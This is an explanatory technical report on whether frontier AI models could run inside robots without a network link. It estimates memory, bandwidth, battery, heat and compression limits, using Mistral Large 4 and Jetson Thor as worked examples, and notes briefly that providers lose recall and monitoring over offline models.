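# Running AI Systems Inside Robots Without a Network Connection: Feasibility and Consequences

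## What moving an AI system into a robot means

An AI system runs onboard when the robot carries the computer that does the calculating. Such a robot can, in principle, keep working with no data link to anything outside it. Most people use capable AI models that run in data centres, on large numbers of specialised chips, and receive requests over a network from a phone, a laptop or a robot. Robot makers have not settled on either arrangement. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) notes that the company Figure runs its humanoid's model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose robot models, runs one of its models on a separate computer. Both firms' models are far smaller than frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Whether a frontier model, or something equally good, could run inside a robot depends on memory,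 power and heat, and on what counts as the same model.

### Weights and copies

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. A number called a weight, or parameter, sets the strength of each connection, and together the weights hold what the model has learned. To train a model, developers feed it enormous amounts of text, images or robot recordings, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of training as taking weeks or months on a vast number of chips.

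A robot only needs to run inference, which means using the finished model to produce outputs, so it does not have to carry the hardware used for training. Inference does not change the model's weights, so a day in a kitchen does not teach the model about that kitchen the way training would. The robot's software can still save maps or notes and feed them back to the model later.

Moving a trained AI model into a robot means copying the file that contains its weights. The original stays where it was, and a fleet of a thousand robots holds a thousand copies. If the developer repairs or deletes the original, each copy stays the same until its robot receives a new file. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a robot builder can take a copy. Developers of closed models keep the file on servers they control and sell access to the outputs. To run a closed model inside a robot,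 its developer would have to put the file on hardware that a customer or a thief can take apart. Developers might therefore keep closed frontier models out of robots for commercial reasons, even if the robots' hardware could run them.

The file is also only part of the product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, web access, software that lets the model use tools, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. A robot builder can copy some of these components along with the weights, but web search stops working without a network connection, as do any checks the provider's staff make on the provider's own logs.

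### Size and speed

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and models that handle pictures split those into tokens too. A model's total number of parameters determines how much memory it takes up. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each token, so the work per token can be much smaller than one would expect from the total. The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters. The rest must stay in memory because they may be used for the next token.

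Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a processor can read from its memory. It matters because the processor has to fetch the weights before it can calculate with them, and on many computers the fetching takes longer than the calculating. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, estimate the time for each operation in a model as

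$$T = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations needed}}{\text{calculations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes to read}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

so that a faster chip gains nothing if the second term is already the larger. The formula gives a best case, and real software runs somewhat slower.

Engineers have two main ways to fit a model onto a smaller computer. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and bandwidth but loses some precision. The result is still the original model in a coarser form. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which produces a different model that resembles the original.

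### The same model, or one just as capable

People who discuss offline robots often confuse two claims. The first is that a particular frontier model could run on a computer inside a robot, fast enough to be useful. Calculations of memory, power and cooling can largely settle this. The second is that a much smaller model could eventually do what the frontier model does. This depends on how training methods improve, so calculations about today's largest models can't settle it. The evidence for it is the record of small models catching up with older large ones.

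Confusing the claims leads to bad inferences. A small model that equals last year's best model on some test does not show that frontier models fit in robots. Likewise, proving that no robot could carry the largest model would not establish how good a model a robot could carry.

The Next Web's *Your robot can't be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already* argues that a single onboard computer cannot combine frontier-level reasoning, quick and predictable response, and freedom from the network; a model small enough for the robot is no longer "frontier-smart". The essay grants that distillation keeps narrowing the gap between small models and frontier ones, but holds that the three-way conflict will remain as long as frontier intelligence needs more power than a robot can carry. If "frontier" means whatever the biggest computers can run at the time, this is close to true by definition,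 and it tells a buyer little about whether next year's small model will be good enough to clear a table.

The second claim also needs a date, because a small model might match today's frontier model in a few years and still trail the frontier model of its own day by as much as ever. Distillation alone cannot close the gap with the newest frontier model, because the method needs an existing, more powerful teacher, as Bengio and colleagues note. A match on one kind of task also may not carry over to another. The same report describes current abilities as "jagged", with models that excel at hard problems and fail at some that look easy, so equal exam scores are weak evidence of equal competence in an unfamiliar room. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists as an open question whether engineers can compress large robot models to run on robot hardware without losing their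 generality.

Even an exact copy of an AI system can perform worse in a robot than in a data centre. Recent models do better on hard problems when they reason at length before answering, and each step of reasoning takes time. A robot with a slower computer may have to act before the model has finished reasoning.

### How a robot's software divides

Many robots that use large models split the work between two layers. The planning layer uses the scene and the instruction to work out what to do next, updating a few times a second. The action layer turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The two layers run asynchronously, with the action layer following the latest plan until the next one arrives. Chiam and colleagues argue that this is why planning can tolerate the delay of a wireless round trip and the action layer cannot. If a frontier model ever goes into a robot, the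 planning layer is the obvious place for it.

Designs differ in how easily their layers can be separated. In a hierarchical design, the planner gives the lower-level controller instructions a person can read, such as a written subtask or a path drawn over the camera image. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, stresses that the planner and controller in such designs can work independently. A builder could therefore replace a planner in the cloud with one on the robot without changing the rest of the system. In a dual-system design, the slow and fast parts train together and exchange internal numbers that people can't interpret. This probably makes a part harder to replace, and it certainly makes the communication between the parts harder to inspect. A monolithic design uses a single network to turn camera images into movements, so it has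 no separate planner to replace.

The most common kind of general robot model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs use only current input and keep no record of earlier input.

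A world action model predicts what the cameras will see in the near future and derives its movements from that prediction. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, put the contrast in terms of output. Given an observation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$, a VLA produces only actions $a$, while a world action model couples them to predicted observations $\hat{o}$:

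$$\text{VLA: } p(a \mid o, \ell) \qquad\qquad \text{world action model: } p(\hat{o}, a \mid o, \ell)$$

In the most direct version, one part generates a short video of the task going well, and another works out which movements would produce what the video shows. Errors in the video carry over into the movements. Generating the video also takes a lot of computation, because the model starts from noise and cleans it up in several passes. Some designs save time by using the video model's internal features without producing the finished video.

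Both kinds of model usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot executes while the computer prepares the next one. Chunks let a slow model control a robot smoothly. But as Jiang and colleagues explain, the more of a chunk the robot carries out before querying the model again, the later it reacts if someone moves a cup it is reaching for. Chunks also cover short network delays, but if the next chunk arrives after the current one ends, the robot runs out of instructions and stalls.

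General-purpose models can also control robots by writing code. Kadam and Parsa mention two Google models from the autumn of 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which plan a task and then write and run control code for a robot arm. They leave the results out of their survey because Google has not published the method.

### Degrees of connection

"Connected" and "offline" are the ends of a range. Four positions on it are worth keeping apart.

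| Degree of connection | Where the large model runs | What happens when the link fails | How a new version arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always linked to the cloud | In a distant data centre | The robot loses its planner, or all of its AI, and falls back on simple local routines | The provider changes the server, and every robot has the new version at once |
| Linked to an on-site server | On a computer in or near the building, often serving several robots | An internet outage need not matter; a failure of the local network has the same effect as losing the cloud | The operator updates the server |
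| Onboard with occasional updates | On the robot | Work continues; logs and updates wait | At the next connection |
| Fully offline | On the robot | There is no link to fail | Someone brings it to the machine by hand |

Published work uses "edge" for both onboard and on-site computing, which can be confusing. In Kadam and Parsa's glossary, edge deployment means running the model on the robot's own computer, while Jiang and colleagues use "edge server" for a machine near the robot. The terms "onboard", "on-site" and "cloud" avoid this ambiguity.

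On-site servers are used because it is hard to put powerful chips in robots. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) gives weight, cost and power as the reasons robots typically use small embedded processors. *ROSA* (2026), which describes a system for serving many factory robots from one pool of chips, points out that a shared server can also run larger models and stay busy, whereas a robot's own processor may idle while the arm moves. Its system still leaves some computing on each robot. *Offload or Overload* (2026) compares onboard, on-site and cloud hardware for robots that move about and handle objects.

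Mixed arrangements are common and do not fit neatly into the table. A robot with a remote planner and a local action layer will keep its balance when the connection drops, but it is not an offline robot, since nothing onboard can work out the next step. Its designers also have to decide how long it may keep following an old plan. Chiam and colleagues list the usual precautions, which are timers that detect when the server has stopped responding and an age limit on outside instructions, after which the robot must ignore them. A robot that does all its computing onboard may still send its camera footage to a remote server each night, in which case it is not offline, because data is leaving the robot.

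### Why people want offline robots, and why others worry

Delay is the reason that engineers give first. The Next Web offers a simple test for whether a control loop can depend on a given route to a computer:

$$L + k\sigma \le B$$

Here $L$ is the typical delay along the route, $\sigma$ is how much the delay varies, $k$ is a safety margin and $B$ is the time available. Both slowness and variation count against the link, because a controller can allow for a steady delay but not for an unpredictable one. Delay is a strong reason to keep the action layer onboard. It matters much less for a planner that has seconds to spare, so delay alone is little reason to put a frontier model inside a robot.

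Unreliable network links are one reason to run an AI system onboard a robot. Warehouses have dead spots, mines and farms may have no coverage, and radio hardly travels through seawater, so an underwater vehicle has to operate alone until it surfaces. To handle situations their designers did not foresee, such machines have to do their reasoning onboard. Privacy is another reason. A household robot that processes its camera images onboard need not send pictures of the bedroom to a company, as long as it doesn't upload them later for another purpose. Military users also face jamming, in which an opponent floods the radio channel with noise. A drone that can finish its task without the channel is less vulnerable to jamming.

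A provider that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask of it, refuse some requests, correct a fault for everyone at once, or suspend a customer. It can do none of this once the model runs inside a robot with no network connection. Bengio and colleagues observe that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody monitors it. Nobody can recall a model in an offline robot either, and people can use it unmonitored, even if its developer never published the weights. Somebody next to the robot may still be able to switch it off, but the provider or an authority in another city cannot. Removing the network connection also prevents some dangers, since an intruder cannot take over a machine that accepts no messages, and the model cannot send a copy of itself anywhere.

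Occasional updates preserve some outside control over a robot, but with a delay. If a developer finds a dangerous fault on Monday and the robot next connects on Friday, it works with the fault until then. Its owner may also be able to put off connecting indefinitely.

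## Calculating what a robot's memory, power and cooling allow

Whether a model fits in a robot's computer is a matter of multiplication:

$$\text{memory for the weights} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

A byte is eight bits, so a model with 8-bit weights needs one byte per parameter and a model with 4-bit weights needs half a byte.

Mistral Large 4, the largest model from the French company Mistral AI, makes a good test case because its size is public. Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, and Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives the parameter count as about 1.05 trillion. At 4 bits the model needs

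$$1.05 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 525\ \text{GB}$$

Jetson Thor, the robot computer that NVIDIA sells, has 128 GB of memory. The model is about four times too big for it.

The 4-bit file is larger than this calculation suggests. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives its size as about 610 GB, or 4.6 bits per parameter. The storage format probably explains part of the difference. NVIDIA describes a 4-bit recipe for the previous model, Mistral Large 3, that compresses only the expert weights and adds scaling factors to limit rounding error. Half a byte per parameter is therefore a lower bound on the size of a "4-bit" model.

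Harsher compression still does not make the model fit in 128 GB, which would require each parameter to take less than one bit. Volunteers have made versions at roughly 2 bits, the smallest of which takes 298 GB according to Spider's Web, and Lautier mentions a nominal 1-bit version of 233 GB. Lautier points out that nobody has published a measurement of how much quality the 2-bit versions lose.

The same calculation in reverse shows that Thor could hold a model of at most 256 billion parameters at 4 bits each. In practice the limit is lower, because the robot's other software also needs memory, as does the KV cache, the model's running record of the text and images it has processed. In user benchmarks on oMLX's page *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, a 24-billion-parameter model used 13 GB with about a thousand tokens in its cache and 34 GB with 128,000.

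Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do this calculation for their leading closed models, because the companies do not disclose the models' sizes. Chiam and colleagues write that frontier language models have reached trillions of parameters, and if so, none of them fits in Thor. Mistral Large 4 is a stand-in for these models, though treating it as their equal is somewhat generous. Lautier ranks it fifth among open-weight models on a general index of ability, and Gerke reports in *Large 4* that the stronger OpenAI and Anthropic models are well ahead of it at software work.

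### Reading the weights fast enough

Suppose an engineer gave Thor enough memory. The next limit is speed. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to read the active parameters again for every token. Memory bandwidth therefore sets the pace, as Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes, and for a single user the ceiling is

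$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{active parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}$$

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts. Each token passes through four of them, plus one that every token shares. News.at, citing the model's documentation, reports about 52 billion active parameters; Gerke, writing about the October preview, gives 49 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, generating each token requires reading 26 GB of weights, or 24.5 GB on Gerke's figure. Thor's memory delivers 273 GB per second, so the model can generate at most 10 to 11 tokens a second.

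A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. One with 40 billion parameters needs only 20 GB and fits easily in Thor, but it generates at most about 14 tokens a second, hardly faster than a model with 26 times as many parameters. This is because speed depends on active size, while total size determines whether the model fits. The table applies both formulas to some other models at 4 bits, ignoring the overheads described above.

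| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory | Read per token | Fits in 128 GB | Ceiling at 273 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 52 billion | 525 GB | 26 GB | No | 10.5 tokens/s |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (dense) | 128 billion | 128 billion | 64 GB | 64 GB | Yes | 4 tokens/s |
| Dense model, 40 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion | 20 GB | 20 GB | Yes | 14 tokens/s |
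| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 60 GB | 3 GB | Yes | 91 tokens/s |

Unsloth's *Mistral 3.5*, a guide to running the dense 128-billion-parameter model at home, recommends 80 GB of memory at 4 bits, which is again more than the 64 GB needed for the weights alone. Mistral AI gives the sizes for Mistral Small 4. By these figures, a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters suits Thor best, because Thor has far more memory than it can read quickly.

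Measurements agree with the formula well enough to trust it as an upper limit. *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026), a study from Google and Purdue University, compares the same 7-billion-parameter robot model on Thor and its predecessor, Orin. Thor has five times Orin's calculating power but ran the model only 1.4 times as fast, close to the 1.3-fold increase in memory bandwidth.

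Real systems can fall well short of the ceiling. Spider's Web reports that a team at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, ran Mistral Large 4 at about 15 tokens a second on a single Apple desktop computer with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. That machine reads 819 GB per second, according to Willison. The report doesn't specify which compressed version the team used. If the active parameters are compressed as much as the rest, any version that fits in 512 GB should allow at least 32 tokens a second, and the smallest 2-bit version about 55, so the team got between a quarter and a half of the ceiling. Thor has exactly a third of the Apple machine's bandwidth, so about 5 tokens a second is a more realistic guess for Thor with extra memory.

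Long inputs slow generation further, because the processor also has to read the KV cache for every token it generates. In the oMLX benchmark, which used an M3 Ultra, the 24-billion-parameter model dropped from 47 tokens a second to 8 as its input grew from about a thousand tokens to 128,000. A robot that keeps hours of observations in the model's input would be slowed this way all day.

At 10 tokens a second, a 50-token instruction to the action layer takes 5 seconds, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds. Those delays might be acceptable when a robot is deciding which room to clean next, but they are too long for it to respond to a falling glass.

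Each new picture would also take the robot about two seconds to process before it produced the first token of a reply. The processor can handle all of a picture's tokens together, so it reads each weight only once. But a picture of 1,000 tokens will use practically every expert in Mistral Large 4, and reading the full 525 GB takes 1.9 seconds at Thor's bandwidth. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per active parameter per token, comes to about $10^{14}$ operations, which takes 0.2 seconds at the 500 trillion operations a second that Vishwanathan and colleagues list for Thor.

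Some robot models are limited by calculating power rather than memory bandwidth. Chiam and colleagues stress that this is usually true of world action models, which generate video in several passes. They cite DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that needed two data-centre GPUs (the chips that run large models) to produce about seven outputs a second. DreamZero would fit easily in Thor's memory, but those GPUs have on the order of twenty times Thor's calculating power, so by simple division Thor would produce about one output every three seconds.

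### Why a data centre gets more from each read

Data centres have faster memory than robots, and they also get more use from each read by batching, which means processing many users' tokens together. Reading a weight from memory takes the same time whether the processor then applies it to one user's token or to several hundred users' tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models make the saving smaller for small groups of users, because different tokens need different experts. If the model spreads tokens evenly over its 128 experts, 32 simultaneous users will together need about 82 of the experts in each layer. With 1,000 users, the processor reads essentially the whole model, 525 GB, at every step. But each step produces 1,000 tokens, so the processor reads about half a gigabyte per token, a fiftieth of what a lone robot has to read.

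A lone robot has no other users with whom to share each read of the model. It generates a single sequence and must finish each token before starting the next. Speculative decoding can recover a little of the lost speed by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check all the guesses in a single read. SomeOddCodeGuy's *Running Llama 3.1 405b q6 and Command-A 111b Q8 on M3 Ultra*, a hobbyist's benchmark, tested this with a dense 405-billion-parameter model from Meta. The time to generate about 320 tokens fell from 255 seconds to 209. Without speculative decoding, that model produced only 1.25 tokens a second, while the same kind of computer ran the much larger Mistral Large 4 at 15. The Meta model was slower because a dense model has to read all its parameters for every token.

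Batching also explains why several robots might share an on-site server. For a VLA, which is usually limited by bandwidth on a data-centre GPU, Chiam and colleagues expect total output to rise almost in proportion to the number of robots in the batch. They found no benefit for DreamZero, a world action model, because a single robot already keeps the GPU's computing units busy and a second robot has to wait. The data centre's advantage with world action models comes from its bigger chips.

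### What the battery can supply

The Thor module measures 100 by 87 millimetres and draws between 40 and 130 watts, according to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025). A sister module, the T3000, has 32 GB of memory and reads it at the same 273 GB per second, and NVIDIA describes it as about half the size and power of the full version. A robot whose model fits in 32 GB therefore loses no reading speed by using the smaller module. The 40-billion-parameter dense model in the table would fit, leaving 12 GB for everything else.

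Chiam and colleagues put a humanoid's battery at about 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and its power draw at a few hundred watts in normal motion, with peaks of a kilowatt or two. A single Blackwell GPU, the current data-centre chip from NVIDIA, draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. If the battery fed nothing else, it would last

$$\frac{2\ \text{kWh}}{1.4\ \text{kW}} = 1.4\ \text{hours} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{2\ \text{kWh}}{1.2\ \text{kW}} = 1.7\ \text{hours}$$

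or about an hour and a half.

A humanoid running one data-centre GPU would last about an hour and a quarter if its body drew 300 watts, and more than half an hour even if the body drew its 2-kilowatt peak the whole time. Chiam and colleagues write that such a GPU would "flatten the battery in minutes", but their own figures don't support this for one chip. It is true of a full server, whose eight GPUs draw 9.6 to 11.2 kilowatts and would empty the battery in 11 to 12.5 minutes. They also write that the chip alone would use more power than the rest of the robot, which is true during normal motion but not at peak power.

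One GPU could not hold Mistral Large 4. Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four Blackwell GPUs to run the 4-bit version, and according to news.at, the examples in the model's documentation use eight. Four GPUs would drain the humanoid's battery in 21 to 25 minutes. Chiam and colleagues are therefore right that a model of this size would drain it in minutes, although their calculation for a single chip is inaccurate.

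Thor mostly avoids the battery problem. At its full 130 watts, it could run by itself for 15 hours on a 2 kWh battery. In a robot whose body uses 300 watts, it would cut the running time from 6.7 hours to 4.7. Experimenters have measured how onboard computing affects battery life in actual robots. Losing two hours is a real drawback, but it doesn't rule Thor out.

The Apple computer that ran Mistral Large 4 is a middle option. It is a desktop machine that draws a few hundred watts at most. If it drew 300 watts, a humanoid whose body used another 300 watts could power it for a little over three hours. So a robot could already carry a compressed trillion-parameter model, if its owner accepted perhaps 15 tokens a second and an unknown loss of quality. The claim that such models "cannot fit in a robot" is true of Thor's 128 GB and of data-centre hardware on a humanoid's battery, but not of every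 computer a humanoid could lift.

### Heat and weight

Practically all the power a chip draws turns into heat, and the robot has to get rid of it. The air needed to carry heat away at a rate $P$ is

$$\text{volume per second} = \frac{P}{\rho\, c\, \Delta T}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), $c$ is its heat capacity (about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree) and $\Delta T$ is how much the air warms on its way through. If the air may warm by 20 degrees, Thor at full power needs about 5 litres a second, which is a small fan's work. A 1.3-kilowatt GPU needs 54 litres a second and an eight-GPU server more than 400.

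A robot could move 54 litres of air a second with a couple of big fans, but transferring the heat from a chip the size of a hand into that air is harder. Data centres use liquid for this, so the robot would have to carry coolant, a pump and a radiator in a torso already full of motors and wiring. It would blow out as much hot air as a small room heater, next to whoever was working with it. Dust and warm weather would make cooling harder still.

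A computer that draws more power also needs a heavier battery. *The edge AI wall* (Tileubay, 2026), an opinion article, describes a vicious circle in which more computing requires heavier batteries and cooling, and the added weight reduces payload and running time. The article gives no measurements, but battery weight can be estimated by assuming an eight-hour shift and storage of 0.2 kWh per kilogram, a typical figure for lithium-ion cells. The battery would weigh about 5 kg for Thor, 52 kg for one Blackwell GPU, and more than 400 kg for eight GPUs. The server itself usually adds over 100 kg.

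Carrying the battery also takes energy, which creates Tileubay's circle. If a 70-kg humanoid uses 300 watts and its power needs rise in proportion to its weight, each kilogram of extra battery requires another 0.17 kg of battery to carry it for the shift. Each addition is smaller than the last, so the 52 kg for one GPU levels off at about 63 kg. That is nearly the humanoid's own weight, and it doesn't include the stronger motors and frame the robot would also need.

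### The same sums in a bigger body

These limits depend on the size of the machine. An electric car with a 75-kWh battery stores almost forty times as much energy as the humanoid, and it has a radiator and room for a server in the boot. The table below shows how long different batteries would last if they powered only the computer. The drone's battery capacity is an assumed round figure.

| Machine | Battery | Jetson Thor, 130 W | One Blackwell GPU | Four GPUs | Eight GPUs |
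|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 0.1 kWh | 46 minutes | 4 to 5 minutes | about 1 minute | about 35 seconds |
| Humanoid | 2 kWh | 15 hours | about 1.5 hours | 21 to 25 minutes | 11 to 12.5 minutes |
| Electric car | 75 kWh | 24 days | 54 to 63 hours | 13 to 16 hours | 7 to 8 hours |

In a moving car, the AI computer shares the battery with the motor. If driving takes 15 kilowatts, the car runs for 5 hours with no AI computer. A Blackwell GPU shortens this to 4.6 hours, which many owners would hardly notice. An eight-GPU server shortens it to about 3 hours, which they would notice, but the car would still be usable. A car could therefore run the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 on the four GPUs that Mistral asks for, though cost and the need for rugged hardware would probably stop a manufacturer before energy use did. Trucks, ships and large farm machines have more room, and many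 have engines that generate electricity as they run.

Even Thor would drain a small drone's battery in under an hour with the propellers off.

### What the human brain proves

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, runs on about 20 watts, and perceives, plans and moves a body without a network connection. People sometimes cite it as proof that a robot could do the same. The argument is sound as far as physical possibility goes, because no law of physics forbids another object of that size and power from doing what the brain already does. General intelligence therefore does not inherently need a data centre.

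Tileubay, who wants robots to do their computing onboard, argues that even unlimited onboard computing at almost no power would face a mathematical limit, because a robot with 10 options at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans. That is a fair objection to planners that search every branch, but people face as many branches when they cook dinner and manage without examining them all. A server couldn't examine them all either, so the problem gives no reason to prefer a data centre to a robot.

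The brain is a much weaker guide to what present chips can do. Thor at full power draws only six or seven times as much power as a brain, so most of the gap between them comes from how they use it. The brain stores the strength of each connection in the connection itself, where the signals pass, while Thor stores its weights in separate memory chips and has to move gigabytes of them to the processor for every token. Engineers are working on memory that does some of the calculating itself. Vishwanathan and colleagues simulated a version of Thor with such memory, at an effective bandwidth of 2,180 GB per second. By the formula above, that would raise the ceiling for Mistral Large 4 to about 84 tokens a second if the model fitted in memory. Yet in their simulations of robot models with up to 100 billion parameters, the larger models still fell short of their minimum of 10 actions a second for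 handling objects safely.

The brain shows that 20 watts can support human competence at human speed, including the everyday physical skill that robots lack. No person can write in 160 languages, as Mistral claims its model can, so the brain isn't evidence that 20 watts is enough for everything a frontier model does.

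## How large models are made smaller, and how fast capability reaches small hardware

When a model is too big for a robot's computer, an engineer can store its weights at lower precision, train a smaller model to imitate it, keep most of it on disk, or build its weights into a chip. Each method has a different drawback.

### Storing each weight with fewer bits

Developers usually train models with 16-bit weights. To cut them to 4 bits, a program splits the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale $s$, and replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of that scale:

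$$w \approx s \times q, \qquad q \in \{-8, -7, \ldots, 7\}$$

Four bits can encode only 16 values, so when one unusually large weight forces a large scale on its block, the small weights around it round to zero. Smaller blocks mean fewer weights are affected, but every block has to store its own scale. These stored scales are part of the reason Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, budgets 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model rather than 0.5.

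Storing a model's weights at 4 bits seems to reduce its quality only slightly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives a rule of thumb, not a controlled measurement, that dense models lose 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests on which the best laptop-sized models then scored 46 or 47. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested the trade-off more systematically in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) and concluded that a larger model at 4 bits beats a smaller one at higher precision. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B with 4-bit weights, so a local copy loses practically nothing.

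Below 4 bits per parameter, engineers get better results by compressing some parts of a model more than others. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. A programmer known as antirez stored most of its experts at about 2 bits per parameter and used 8 bits for the parts that process every token. The file takes 80.8 GB, or 2.3 bits per parameter, so it would fit in Thor's 128 GB of memory. Thor's memory bandwidth would cap its speed at between 21 and 74 tokens a second, depending on how many of the active parameters are stored at 8 bits.

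Hugging Face ranks this as the best model for a 128 GB laptop in May 2026, with an index score of 47. Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model from Alibaba that takes only 15 GB at 4 bits, scored 46. But both scores are for the uncompressed versions, and the 2-bit model probably loses more than the 4-bit one, so Qwen may well be better in practice. Compression can also change how a model handles dangerous requests, which this kind of index doesn't measure.

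### Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts a small model (the student) until its probabilities come close. At each position $t$ in a text, the algorithm compares the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ with the student's $p_S$ over all tokens $v$, and minimises the total

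$$\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. These probabilities contain more information than the right answer alone. If the teacher rates "mug" almost as likely as "cup", and "river" as very unlikely, the student picks up something about cups. A developer who can reach the teacher only through a paid service may get nothing but text, and then trains the student on the teacher's written answers.

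The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with the written reasoning of its R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, the standard version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the version trained on R1's output scored 62%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, the scores were closer, at 70% and 74%. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the distilled version also reasons at length before it answers. Still, we would expect this pattern if student models learn ways of reasoning more easily than facts.

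Developers of closed models can use related methods to release a small model without releasing the original. According to Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*, Meta derived Muse Glimmer, which can run on a single GPU, from its closed Spark 1.2 model. Robot builders can download Glimmer's weights.

### Leaving most of the model on a disk

A computer can run a mixture-of-experts model by keeping the shared layers and the most frequently used experts in memory and loading the others from a solid-state drive when a token is routed to them. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*, by dsebastien, credits this technique with allowing trillion-parameter models to run on a Mac with 96 GB of memory.

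The weights stay the same, so the method costs no quality, but it costs a great deal of time. If a token needs $B$ bytes of weights and a share $h$ of them is already in memory, the time per token is at least

$$t = \frac{hB}{M} + \frac{(1-h)B}{D}$$

where $M$ is the memory bandwidth and $D$ is the reading speed of the drive. Mistral Large 4 needs 26 GB per token at 4 bits, and a fast drive reads about 7 GB a second. Even if four-fifths of the required weights are already in Thor's memory, each token takes 0.8 seconds and a 50-token instruction takes 41.

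Pictures take even longer to process because each one uses nearly every expert, so the computer has to read the roughly 400 GB that didn't fit in memory. This takes about a minute for each new view. That is too slow for a robot to look around a room, but the robot could still use such a model to plan the next day's work overnight.

### Building the weights into the chip

Ordinary chips fetch weights from memory so that they can run any model. Designers can avoid this by hardwiring a chip for one model, making each weight a fixed part of the circuit beside the unit that multiplies by it. The chip then has no weights to fetch, so memory bandwidth no longer limits its speed. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has built such a chip for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and claims about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Thor's memory would limit the same model to 68 tokens a second at 4 bits.

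Taalas stored some of the weights at 3 bits and acknowledges that this reduced quality. The model's age is a bigger problem. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, and Epoch AI lists its GPQA Diamond score as 26%, on a four-option test where guessing would score 25%. Less than a year later, other developers' models of the same size scored above 60%. Since a new model needs a new chip, a robot maker would have to bet that its chosen model will still be good enough when the robot ships and for years afterwards.

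Large models would also need many chips, about 130 for Mistral Large 4 if each chip holds 8 billion parameters. Hardwiring therefore looks better suited to a finished action layer or speech recognition than to a planner that its developer wants to keep improving.

### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far models that run on one gaming GPU lag behind the best models of any size. It counted models of up to 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, assuming 4-bit weights and about 8,000 tokens of input. Epoch AI fitted a line to each group's best scores over time and averaged the distance between the two lines. The lag was 6 to 12 months, and was longest on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

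Epoch AI's later figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which are far too big for a robot. The figures give a rough minimum for how long capability takes to reach robots, since a model that fits in a robot cannot be ahead of the best open-weight model.

| Models compared with the frontier | Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit on one gaming GPU | August 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
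| Fit on one gaming GPU | August 2025 | MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| Fit on one gaming GPU | August 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Fit on one gaming GPU | August 2025 | LMArena votes | 12.4 months |
| Open-weight, any size | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Open-weight, any size | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Open-weight, any size | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

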